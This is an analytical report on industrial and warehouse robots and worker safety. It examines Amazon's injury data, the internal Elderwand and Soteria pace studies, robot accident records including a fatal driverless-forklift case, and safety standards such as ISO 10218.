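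Work can also move to people whom the trial does not count. Somebody has to put empty bins on the robots, take off the full ones and deal with breakdowns. Suppose a picker used to spend 20 minutes on ten orders, including the equivalent jobs, and now spends 10 minutes, while a colleague spends five minutes on those jobs. The picker's rate has doubled, but total labour has fallen from 20 minutes to 15, so output per hour of labour has risen by only a third, and a company could truthfully announce either figure.

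Vendors choose where to run their trials and which results to publicise. They have good reason to pick a site with long walking distances, small orders and a keen manager, and little reason to publicise failures. Two of the four Dutch companies whose managers described their robots had disappointing results. If a vendor ran ten trials with an average gain of 30%, one might well show a gain of 100%, and customers would hear about that one.

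A buyer can guard against most of this by asking for the total hours worked per correct order shipped, counting everyone involved, including technicians, over several ordinary weeks. The baseline should be the same site after it has improved its routes and packaging but before any robots arrive. Better still, the warehouse could alternate shifts with and without the robots to see whether they work, though it would lose some output if they do.

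## Injury rates in warehouses with robots

Robots that bring shelves to a picker's station save the picker miles of walking. They also leave the picker reaching, twisting and bending in one place all day, usually faster than before. Most of the evidence on how this affects injuries comes from Amazon, which has run warehouses with and without robots for years and must report injuries at both kinds to OSHA. Academics, unions, journalists and Senate staff have studied Amazon's records and disagree about whether robots make the work safer, partly because they define severe injuries differently.

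### One strained back, three possible labels

US employers must record an injury if, among other things, it leads to missed work, restricted duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. If a picker strains their back and stays home for three days, the employer records a lost-time injury. If a manager instead assigns the picker to check labels, the employer records a light-duty injury. If the picker gets an ice pack from the warehouse's first-aid clinic and returns to their station, the employer may not have to record anything.

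Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, call an injury severe if it causes missed work and non-severe if it does not, even if it leads to lighter or different duties. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of four labour unions, counts an injury as "serious" in *Primed for Pain* (2021) if it leads to either missed work or light duty.

A non-severe injury can still keep a worker from normal duties for a long time. According to the unions' report, Amazon's US logistics sites recorded 24,505 lost-time and light-duty injuries in 2020. These injuries led to about 1.4 million days of missed or restricted work, an average of 57 days per injury. Nearly two-thirds of those days were on light duty.

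### Fewer absences and more light duty

Burtch and colleagues analysed injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. They estimated that centres with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe injuries than traditional centres. Amazon did not assign robots to centres at random, so the two groups may also have differed in their goods, buildings or staff.

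At an illustrative site with 4 severe and 4 non-severe injuries per 100 workers a year, these changes would reduce severe injuries to 2.4 and raise non-severe ones to 7.1. The total would rise from 8 to 9.5, but a manager who tracked only injuries that caused missed work would report a large improvement.

With a 40% decrease in severe injuries and a 77% increase in non-severe ones, a site's total rises only if it starts with more than about 0.52 non-severe injuries for each severe one (0.40 / 0.77). At a site with 6 severe injuries and 2 non-severe ones, these changes would give 3.6 and 3.5, and the total would fall from 8 to 7.1.

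*Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, an account of the study from Greenwood's university, George Mason, attributes the fall in severe injuries to robots taking over heavy lifting and long walks. Non-severe injuries rose most in busy periods, such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays.

Burtch and colleagues used these peaks to test whether the pace of work caused the injuries. They compared sprains and strains with cuts, fractures and bruises, at sites with and without robots, in busy and ordinary periods. Suppose that in a busy period strains rose by 30% at sites with robots and 15% at the others, while cuts rose by 10% at both. Inexperienced temporary staff or crowded aisles would probably have increased cuts as well, so the extra 15-point rise in strains would suggest that repetitive, fast work was the cause. They found a relative increase in sprains and strains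 at robotic sites during peaks. This is better evidence about the cause than the overall 77% figure, because many fixed differences between the sites cancel out.

The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People who worked with robots described the job as "not physically exhausting" and better than working at an older site, but also reported much higher targets, in some cases two to three times the pick rate at warehouses without robots. Some described burnout or said they "zone out". These accounts are compatible with more strain injuries, because a day of walking tires people by the evening, while repeated reaching may take months to injure a shoulder.

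### Why the unions' figures point the other way

The unions' researchers found that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, compared with 5.1 at similar sites without robots. Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020) reports that journalists at Reveal, a US investigative outlet, had found serious injuries to be more than 50% more common at warehouses with robots between 2016 and 2019. Like the unions, Reveal's *What are injury rates like at Amazon warehouses?* (2020) counts injuries that lead to job restrictions as serious.

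The definition could explain the clash if all the extra injuries were light-duty ones. To check this, the table separates injuries that led to missed work from those that led to light duty. The rates come from *Primed for Pain* and, for 2021, the Strategic Organizing Center's *The Injury Machine* (2022). They are per 100 full-time workers at warehouses that ship small and medium-sized items. The totals also include recordable injuries that led to neither.

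| Year | Lost time, no robots | Lost time, robots | Light duty, no robots | Light duty, robots | All recordable, no robots | All recordable, robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| 2018 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| 2019 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 2020 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| 2021 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

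In 2019, light-duty injuries made up about two-thirds of the gap in serious injuries between sites with and without robots. The remaining third was lost-time injuries, which do conflict with Burtch and colleagues' estimate. They were 24% more common at sites with robots, whereas the estimate implies they would be 40% less common. In 2017 and 2018, they were at least 60% more common. Of the four years that overlap with the study, only 2020 shows its pattern of fewer lost-time injuries and more light-duty injuries at sites with robots.

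The choice of warehouses may explain some of the conflict between the two analyses. The unions compared 46 sites with robots and 20 without, and left out warehouses for bulky goods. Burtch and colleagues' 141 centres probably include some bulky-goods warehouses. If workers at the traditional sites in that sample were lifting televisions and furniture, their severe injuries would make the robotic sites look safer.

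In 2018 Amazon also introduced a programme of light-duty jobs for workers too badly hurt to do their normal work. According to the Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* (2023), lost-time injuries fell from 80% of Amazon's serious injuries in 2018 to 26% in 2022. The safety director for the robotic warehouses wrote in an internal email that extending the programme to every fulfilment centre could cut lost-time injuries and compensation costs by 70%.

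The email suggests that some sites adopted the programme before others. If the robotic sites adopted it earlier or used it more, they would have recorded fewer severe injuries and more non-severe ones even if the robots had no effect. Between 2018 and 2020, lost-time injuries did fall faster at the robotic sites, by 73% compared with 43% at sites without robots.

The total number of recordable injuries is a safer guide than either category alone, because moving an injured picker to light duty cannot change it. That total was higher at the robotic sites in all five years, although the unions' rates adjust only for hours worked and not for differences in staff, such as age or experience. Both analyses found more light-duty injuries at robotic sites, so the evidence for that is fairly strong, and much stronger than the evidence that robots prevent absences.

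### More items an hour

Candace Dixon worked as a stower at an Amazon warehouse, putting products onto racks that robots brought to a station and then took away. Dixon had to place an item every 11 seconds, or about 330 an hour, using a stepladder for the high shelves and squatting to lift heavy boxes. After two months and nearly 100,000 items, Dixon had bulging discs and chronic back pain, which a doctor attributed entirely to the job. Anway, a law student writing on the labour-law blog OnLabor, retells the case from Reveal's reporting. Dixon's injury was one of 422 the warehouse recorded in 2018.

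Carrier Management (2020), also citing Reveal, gives targets of about 100 items an hour at traditional warehouses and up to 400 at robotic ones. Workers at traditional sites spend much of each hour walking between shelves, which rests their arms and back. When robots remove the need to walk, workers lose that rest and spend the time reaching for more items to meet the higher target.

If people work faster with robots, injuries per worker can rise while injuries per item fall. In 2019, serious injuries per worker were 55% higher at the robotic sites. If those workers also handled twice as many items as workers at other sites, they would have had about 22% fewer serious injuries per item (1.55 / 2 = 0.78). A company could then truthfully report that injuries per item were lower with robots, even though each worker was more likely to get hurt.

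Amazon's response to the pandemic offers a rough test of the effect of pace. The company stopped disciplining people for working slowly in March 2020 and resumed in October. Sites with robots had 44% more recordable injuries than other sites in 2019, about 15% more in 2020 and 28% more in 2021. These figures are consistent with the unions' argument that the robots did most harm when Amazon enforced its targets. But the gap had already narrowed from 62% in 2018 before the pandemic, which also brought new staff, social distancing and changes in demand.

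*Peak Seasons, Peak Injuries* (2024), an interim report from the US Senate's committee on health, education, labour and pensions, cites internal records of just under 45 injuries per 100 Amazon warehouse workers during Prime Day 2019. This must be the number of injuries there would be if that week's rate lasted all year, because the graph the report used shows it beside the industry's annual rate. Fewer than one worker in 100 was injured that week, although the report describes the figure as almost half of Amazon's warehouse workers.

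Amazon's rate of recordable injuries for that week was a little over 10 per 100 workers, so OSHA's statistics left out more than three-quarters of the injuries the company logged. Many of those left out were bruises and small cuts. The committee's staff also found that on-site clinics kept treating people who should have seen a doctor. OSHA has repeatedly cited Amazon for failing to record injuries.

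### Project Elderwand's limit on picks

Around 2021, an Amazon team tried to work out how many picks a person's lower back could tolerate in a shift, in a study called Project Elderwand. *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a Senate HELP Committee report, describes this study and an earlier one called Project Soteria. The committee's majority staff, who worked for its chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders, learned of both from testimony in a legal case. Amazon gave them only eight internal documents about its research on speed and injuries.

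The Elderwand team proposed a limit of 1,940 picks per ten-hour shift at robotic warehouses, or about 216 in each of the nine working hours. Pickers averaged 2,398 picks a shift (266 an hour) and could exceed 3,000 at some sites. Some pickers told Senate staff that their target was 350 an hour.

According to the team's document, the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons, nerves and joints) by 19.1%. The limit would cut the number of picks by the same percentage, from 2,398 to 1,940. Risk would fall by that percentage only if it were proportional to the number of picks.

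The document's other estimate, that injury risk rises by 0.7% to 0.9% for every additional 100 items in a shift, implies a much smaller benefit. Removing 458 picks would reduce the risk by only about 3% to 4% (4.58 × 0.7% = 3.2% and 4.58 × 0.9% = 4.1%). The Senate report repeats both estimates without noting the conflict.

The smaller estimate may be too low if it comes from comparing different pickers. Experienced pickers tend to work faster and may also lift more safely, which would hide some of the harm from working faster. The two figures may also cover different injuries, since one is for musculoskeletal disorders and the other is for injury risk in general. Neither figure comes from slowing pickers down and counting their injuries.

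With the limit in place, Amazon would need about 24% more picking shifts to handle the same goods (2,398 / 1,940). Because more people would be doing the work, total injuries would rise by about 19% if each picker's risk fell by 4%, and would stay the same if it fell by 19.1%. A limit could still be right, since people have a claim to protection from excessive strain whatever happens to the total, but Amazon would need to know which estimate of the fall in risk was more accurate.

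Amazon never enforced the limit. The team wanted to adapt software that already offered workers a 30-second break every hour to stretch or breathe deeply, so that it would stop assigning items to anyone working too fast for the limit. Amazon approved a small trial. Its lawyers later told the committee that the tool had not worked effectively, and a company witness explained that the software could not enforce the limit. This software problem isn't evidence that slower picking would fail to protect workers' backs. The team had said beforehand that the trial would be too small to show any effect on injuries.

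A useful trial would have to be large. If pickers have eight recordable injuries per 100 people a year, Amazon would need about 5,000 pickers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% reduction. To detect a 4% reduction, it would need about 120,000 in each group. A smaller trial would be possible if it counted injuries that need only first aid, which are much more common.

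### Project Soteria and Amazon's reply

Project Soteria began in 2020, when injuries at Amazon's warehouses unexpectedly fell 40% from the previous year. A team analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees and 42 possible influences, including the weight people lifted, customer demand and disciplinary warnings. Work rate was among the factors most strongly correlated with injuries. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. The team also estimated that every additional 15 hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

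The team recommended extending the pause in discipline for slow work and offering more time off. Senior managers refused both and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". The team then calculated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour with no increase in injuries if Amazon made seven other changes. One was a large increase in warnings, which the same document had linked to injuries.

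Soteria's evidence that speed causes injuries is suggestive, but it has a serious weakness, which is that an injury may begin before the warning that appears to cause it. For example, a picker with a sore shoulder may slow down, get a warning for slowness and report the injury a week later. The effects of policy changes were also hard to separate, because Amazon stopped monitoring work rates, suspended warnings and allowed unlimited unpaid time off within a few weeks of one another.

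Soteria had proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new rack reached a worker. In 2022, Amazon asked a second internal team, Core AI, to check Soteria's work. Core AI reported no statistically significant causal link between speed and injuries. Faster workers had fewer injuries, and people who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that some workers were intrinsically more likely to be injured, which it called "frailty". Amazon dropped the plan for pauses and told the committee that Core AI had exposed flaws in Soteria's methods.

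Core AI's comparison has much the same weakness as Soteria's. The team matched people's injuries with their speed on the same day and could not follow individuals over time. As its report acknowledges, somebody who had slowed down because of pain would therefore count as a slow worker who got hurt. The team also had no data on the targets people were trying to meet.

Comparing the injury rates of fast and slow workers, even if they are measured perfectly, would not show what happens when everybody speeds up. Suppose experienced pickers handle 250 items an hour and have 4 injuries per 100 people a year, while new pickers handle 100 items and have 8 injuries. Raising both groups' targets by 50 items an hour might increase their injury rates to 5 and 10. The higher targets would have harmed both groups, but the faster pickers would still have half the injury rate of the slower ones.

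Amazon also collected evidence that avoids some of these problems. For three months in 2021, it moved pickers at a warehouse in Washington State to a different job for at least a quarter of each shift, and their musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50%. The average pick rate dropped from 300 to 260 at first but ended above its starting level. The pilot covered one site for a short time, so the number of injuries was probably small, but rotation deserved a larger trial because it might protect people without a lasting loss of output. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but it gave the committee no evidence connecting this with the pilot.

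Core AI did get a more modest change approved. In 2023 Amazon tested holding its short safety meetings every two weeks instead of every four for people in their first six months. It concluded that the meetings reduced musculoskeletal disorders in that group. Workers told Senate staff that nobody could follow the lifting technique in the training videos and still reach the target.

### Inspectors, appeals and later injury rates

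Washington State's safety regulator issued Amazon four citations in 2021 and 2022 to try to make it slow the pace of work. Its inspectors blamed injuries on the very high pace and on the way Amazon monitored and disciplined workers. One citation concerned the Kent warehouse, where managers had earlier been required to follow AutoFlow. Amazon appealed, and by December 2024, according to the Senate report, the administrative agency that heard the case had overturned the citations and the state planned to appeal. The outcome shows how hard it is to prove that a particular pace is unlawful, but it doesn't settle whether a slower pace would prevent injuries.

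Federal inspectors have focused on specific movements. *In Denial* describes citations at seven warehouses, covering 22 job tasks and almost 1,600 workers, in which OSHA directed Amazon to reduce repetition and provide more breaks. By late 2024, four states required warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas. Knowing the quota makes it easier for pickers to challenge, but disclosure alone does not lower a target of 350 items an hour.

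Across all its warehouses, Amazon had 9.0 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2019 and 6.5 in 2023, a fall of 27%. However, 2019 was an unusually bad year, and the rate fell only about 10% between 2017 and 2023. The average for all US warehouses in 2023 was 4.8. These figures combine sites with and without robots, so they cannot show whether newer robots are safer or whether Amazon has changed how people work with them.

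### Why factory robots may have the opposite effect

Research on manufacturing is more favourable to robots. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared US areas where local industries had adopted more or fewer industrial robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in an area's exposure to robots reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year. The paper also used German data on the same people over time, and found that greater exposure reduced the physical intensity of work by about 4% and disability by about 5%.

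The contrast probably arises because the robots take over different parts of the job. A welding robot, often behind a fence, takes over the heavy work and the exposure to heat and fumes, while people load, inspect or program. Amazon's shelf robots remove much of the walking but leave people to do the repetitive reaching. A robot that picked items from the racks would be more like the welding robot, and might reduce strains as long as the remaining workers did not have to keep up with it.

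The two bodies of research also measure different things. Gihleb and colleagues estimated effects across whole areas, so their American result includes factories where dangerous jobs were eliminated and the people who did them left. It does not show that someone who keeps their job and starts working beside a robot becomes safer. The German result comes closer to showing this. The American areas with more robots also had more deaths related to drugs or alcohol, possibly because people lost work. Factory injury logs would not include these deaths.

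### Harm without a mistake about the robot

Well-calibrated trust can help a worker avoid a robot's errors or stay out of its path, but it would not prevent strain injuries. A picker could know exactly how reliable the shelf robots are, follow every correct instruction and catch every wrong one. This picker would show no over-reliance or under-reliance by the measures used for decision aids, but would still lift and reach 2,398 times in an average shift, which causes strain even when every pick is correct. A more reliable robot could even increase the strain, because fewer breakdowns would mean less rest for the picker.

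Pickers also have little opportunity to learn what pace is safe for them. At eight recordable injuries per 100 workers a year, most people will go several years without one, whether they pick 216 items an hour or 266. Pain may appear only after months, when it is hard to trace to a particular shift or target. Workers who worked out a safe pace might not be free to follow it. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees at Amazon kept up with targets they thought unfair because they could lose their jobs if they fell behind.

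The people who set the targets and design the work therefore have to provide most of the protection. Amazon's software already counts each worker's picks and controls when the next rack arrives. It could send racks more slowly to anyone approaching a limit, with no penalty for the lower count, which would protect workers' backs whether or not they trusted the robots.

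## Accident records: how robots injure people directly

Robots can strain people through the pace of work, and they can also strike, crush or trap them. Whether the person misjudged the robot could matter a great deal in these accidents. US records describe more than a thousand injuries and deaths involving robots, but they rarely show what the person expected the robot to do.

### Deaths, severe accidents and compensation claims

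*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths by searching a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then reading the descriptions. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the person. At least 24 people died during maintenance on a robot. The descriptions specify the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

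*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the reports that employers must send to OSHA when an injury leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers or fractured bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) included much milder injuries. The researchers screened 2,399 claims to the state's insurance fund and judged 1,076 to be robot-related. About 85% were medical-only, meaning that the person missed no more than seven days of work. An injury that kept a picker home for three days would be medical-only in Ohio but would count as severe in Burtch and colleagues' study of Amazon.

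| | Layne | Sanders and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area and years | US, 1992–2017 | US, 2015–2022 | Ohio, 2001–2020 |
| Cases | 41 deaths | 77 severe accidents | 1,076 claims |
| Average per year | 1.6 | 9.6 | 54 |
| Stationary robots | 34 (83%) | 54 (70%) | 937 (87%) |
| Mobile robots | 7 (17%) | 23 (30%) | 64 (6%) |

Adding these counts would be a mistake, because a finger amputation in Ohio in 2016 could appear in both of the last two columns. Each source also misses cases. Layne found six deaths in Ohio over 26 years, while the Ohio fund has one robot-related claim with death benefits over 20 years. The different periods may explain part of the gap, but the fund also leaves out most very large employers, which insure themselves. Layne's count is probably too low, since the search omitted terms such as "manipulator" or "AMR".

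Many of the Ohio claims did not involve a robot hitting anyone. The robot had no power in 202 of them. Another 222 came from overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts for a robot, and 114 came from falls, slips and trips. People were struck by an object or caught in equipment in 445 claims (41%), and in some of those the object may not have been the robot.

Lost-time claims made up 15% of claims but 91% of the $8.3 million cost, and six people with permanent total disabilities accounted for almost half of the total cost. A factory that judged its safety by the number of claims could therefore improve its record by preventing cuts and bruises while doing little to prevent disabling accidents.

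### Did cobots cause three-quarters of Ohio's claims?

Suresh and colleagues report that 815 of the 1,076 claims (75.7%) involved robot arms in collaborative applications. These injuries did not necessarily happen in unfenced workspaces shared with cobots. The reviewers had only one to three sentences about each injury, and in 590 of all the claims they could not tell whether the robot was in a cage.

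They identified only 336 claims with uncaged robots. Even if all 336 were among the 815 collaborative claims, the robot in the other 479 was either caged or not described clearly enough to tell. At least 59% of the collaborative claims therefore lack evidence of a shared, unfenced workspace.

The dates are another reason to doubt the "collaborative" label. Cobots were rare before 2011, and US standards had no guidelines for collaborative robot arms until 2012. If the yearly number of claims fell at a steady rate over the study period, about 640 claims came from 2001 to 2010. Only 261 claims in the whole study were outside the collaborative group, so even if all of those came from the first decade, nearly 380 of that decade's claims would still be labeled collaborative.

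The reviewers probably used "collaborative" for most jobs in which a person worked with a robot. Their examples of collaborative applications include welding and material handling, and welders had more claims than any other occupation. A welder who loads parts into a fixture, steps outside the fence and starts the robot works with it but not beside it. The robot industry has also struggled with the term. According to IDEC, a maker of automation equipment, the 2025 revision of the main international standard dropped "collaborative robot" and refers only to collaborative applications.

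Annual claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. This is plausible, especially as factories were installing more robots, but the study does not compare the trend with injuries that did not involve robots. If all factory claims halved because Ohio's factories employed fewer people or became safer in general, robot standards might have contributed little to the fall. Researchers could check this using the same fund's other claims.

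### Why none of the counts gives an hourly risk

None of the three sources records how many hours people spent near robots, so researchers cannot divide injuries by hours to calculate the risk of working beside one. Suresh and colleagues also did not have reliable employee counts for all the businesses, so they could not calculate injuries per worker.

Stationary robots caused 54 severe accidents and mobile robots 23, but we can't tell whether mobile robots are safer without knowing how many hours people spent near each kind. If people spent equal time near both, stationary robots would be more than twice as dangerous per hour. But if they spent four times as long near stationary robots, mobile robots would be about 70% more dangerous per hour (23 compared with 54 / 4 = 13.5).

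The same problem affects the figures on maintenance, although it is clearer there which work is more dangerous. There were 24 deaths during maintenance and 17 at other times. If maintenance took up 5% of the time people spend near robots, an hour of it would be about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work. At 20%, it would still be nearly six times as deadly.

Dividing deaths by the number of robots would not give a reliable measure of risk, because robots differ in how much they expose people. Deaths per robot have probably fallen, since Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the second 13, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. But that rate counts a robot that runs behind a fence all night, exposing no one, the same as a cobot on a busy bench that may have a person within reach for the whole shift.

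### The driverless forklift in Washington State

In December 2015, a 45-year-old dock coordinator died at a water-bottling plant in Washington State, after about a year in the job. Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) reconstructs the accident from preliminary data. The plant moved pallets of water bottles with driverless forklifts that steered by lasers and reflectors. Long strips of plastic wrapping often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks. If a strip hung in front of a forklift's safety sensors, the forklift treated it as an obstacle, stopped and sounded an alarm until somebody removed the strip.

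An alarm sounded that day, and investigators believe the coordinator went to pull out a strip without pressing the emergency stop. He probably bent or knelt under the raised forks, where the sensors could not detect him. Once he had removed the strip, the sensors no longer detected an obstacle, so the forklift resumed its task. The forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover. Another worker heard noises over the radio, found him slumped over the forklift, and pressed the emergency stop when it began to move again.

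The manufacturer instructed workers in its manual to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. The forklift would then have stayed still until someone reset it by hand. Without that step, pulling out the plastic restarted the forklift.

OSHA's robot manual describes a similar accident. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then signalled the robot to continue its program, and the robot struck the worker. In both cases, the worker fixed a fault that was the only thing keeping the machine still.

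The coordinator may have wrongly assumed that the forklift would stay stopped or could detect him. If he had removed many strips without being hurt, that experience would have encouraged the mistake. But the investigators did not report how he had dealt with earlier alarms.

He may also not have known the emergency-stop rule. It was in the manual, but it is unclear whether he had read the manual or received training on the rule. Signs on the forklift did warn people not to stand under raised forks. The first recommendation in Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues' *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* is that employers put the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own written procedures. This may hint that the plant had not done so, although the advice would suit any employer.

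He may also have been under time pressure, since the alarm would have continued until somebody cleared the obstacle. OSHA lists pressure to resume work as a common source of robot hazards, but nothing in the account shows that anyone was hurrying him.

The evidence is strongest for inadequate safeguarding. The forklift could restart and lower its forks with a person under them, whatever that person knew or believed. State rules also required the employer to keep people from going under raised forks.

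All three of Schoonover and colleagues' recommendations rely on procedures, training and spot checks. OSHA generally prefers to remove a hazard or add engineering controls, because these don't depend on a person remembering what to do. Wrapping that didn't tear would have removed most of the reasons to reach under the forks. A forklift that restarted only after someone pressed a button, from a position where they could see under the forks, would have protected a worker who forgot the rule.

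If the forklifts stopped for plastic 20 times a shift and each manual reset took a minute, the plant would lose 20 minutes of forklift time per shift. This delay would give managers a good reason to fix the wrapping, but it might also tempt someone to bypass the reset.

### Over-trust is rarely visible in the files

To conclude that over-trust caused an accident, investigators would need evidence that the worker expected the robot to do something it could not do, and acted on that expectation. If the worker died, investigators can't ask what they expected. Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues had a category for what the person believed, and a description of one to three sentences would seldom have included that information. Sanders and colleagues call for more structured and detailed accident reports.

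Other deaths that Layne summarises are just as hard to classify. In 1984, a die-casting robot's arm struck a worker who had entered its cell without shutting off the power. Another person was on top of a robot looking for maintenance tools when the moulding machine began a cycle. In a third case, a light sensor was accidentally tripped and a robotic platform struck someone. The first two people may have trusted the robot to stay still, thought it was off, or not thought about it. The third may not have made any decision to trust the machine.

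The files show that all these robots had power and that nobody had properly locked them out. Lockout means cutting off a machine's energy and locking the switch so that nobody can turn it back on while a person is working inside. These facts are a firmer basis for prevention than a guess about the worker's state of mind.

A machine's log could sometimes show whether a shortcut was common. At the bottling plant, investigators could have counted how often in the previous month workers had cleared an obstacle without pressing the emergency stop, if the forklifts kept such records. If workers had skipped the step 95 times out of 100, the shortcut was normal practice, and one person's misplaced trust would explain little. If almost everyone else had pressed the button, investigators would have more reason to ask what this worker knew or expected. They would still need interviews to distinguish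 trust from habit.

### Stops, distances and force limits

Engineers can limit the harm a robot does without relying on people to judge the robot correctly. The simplest method is a protective stop, in which the robot stops automatically when a sensor detects a person. In one version OSHA describes, the motors keep their power, but the control system holds the robot still and monitors it for movement. The robot may restart by itself only if the system has confirmed that nobody is in the protected space. The forklift in Washington restarted once its sensors no longer detected an obstacle, but they did not cover the space under the forks.

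Speed and separation monitoring slows a robot as a person approaches and stops it before the two can touch. The distance needed depends on how far the person and the robot can each move before the robot stops. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to brake, the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm 0.25 metres. The system must start to react while they are still at least 0.89 metres apart, plus a margin for outstretched hands and sensor errors.

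If the arm has slowed to 0.25 metres per second and can brake in 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to about 0.36 metres. A robot can therefore work quickly when nobody is nearby and slow down to let someone come closer. But the sensors must detect the part of the body at risk. Sanders and colleagues recommend systems that can detect individual hands and feet, because a scanner that detects only a person's torso may not prevent a finger amputation.

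Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle enough to avoid injury. Slowing the robot is very effective because a moving object's energy is proportional to the square of its speed. An arm whose moving parts have an effective mass of 10 kilograms carries 5 joules at 1 metre per second but about 0.3 joules at 0.25 metres per second. The permitted force and pressure depend on the part of the body and on whether it can move away or is trapped against something. OSHA says that contact with sensitive areas such as the face and throat should be prevented altogether.

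A low force can still be dangerous if it acts on a small area. A force of 100 newtons spread over a 10-square-centimetre pad gives a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre, but on an edge of 0.1 square centimetres the pressure is 100 times as high. The gripper and the part it holds therefore need testing as well as the arm, since an arm that is safe with a padded gripper may be unsafe when it picks up sheet metal.

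These methods protect people best while the robot is running automatically, but most of the deaths Layne found happened during maintenance, when some safeguards may be inactive. Workers should therefore normally lock out the power. If a worker has to be near a powered robot to program or repair it, OSHA's manual limits its speed to 250 millimetres per second. The worker also holds a three-position switch that lets the robot move only while it is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder, as a panicking worker might, stops the robot.

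### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 applies to robot manufacturers, and Part 2 to companies that build robots into workstations. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), the new version includes requirements for collaborative applications, previously in a separate document. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, such as limits on speed or force, up from only a few in the 2011 version.

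The US standards body ANSI lists a new test for the maximum force of one class of robots, as well as cybersecurity requirements. Cybersecurity matters for physical safety because someone who could change a robot's speed limit over a network might make it dangerous without any change a worker could see.

The three accident studies cannot show whether the revision works, because their data end by 2022. Robots already in use also don't gain new safety functions when a standard changes. The United States and Canada adopt the standard through their own national versions, and OSHA's manual still refers to the US version from 2012. Driverless forklifts come under a different standard, ISO 3691-4, and ISO has been drafting another for mobile robots in industrial workplaces.

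### Robots that fall when they lose power

Cutting the power makes most stationary robots safer, but it can make a humanoid fall over. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules, nearly 100 times the energy of the moving arm in the earlier example. Limiting the energy of a humanoid's arms would not protect someone it falls on.

ISO's draft standard 25785-1 covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage, when national bodies comment on the text. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, which would rule out some remotely operated humanoids. A second part is planned on using these robots in particular workplaces. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* says work on the humanoid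 standard began in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply before then, from 20 January 2027, but Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that none of five relevant ISO documents had been published when an industry guide reviewed them. Manufacturers will therefore have to show that their humanoids are safe without a finished standard for walking robots. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that China has proposed writing these standards by 2028, covering safety, testing and performance.

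Companies are already developing humanoids without waiting for these standards. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely close to people. A factory considering such a robot would need to know how it stops without falling, how far it could fall if that fails, and whether its sensors can detect someone kneeling at its feet.
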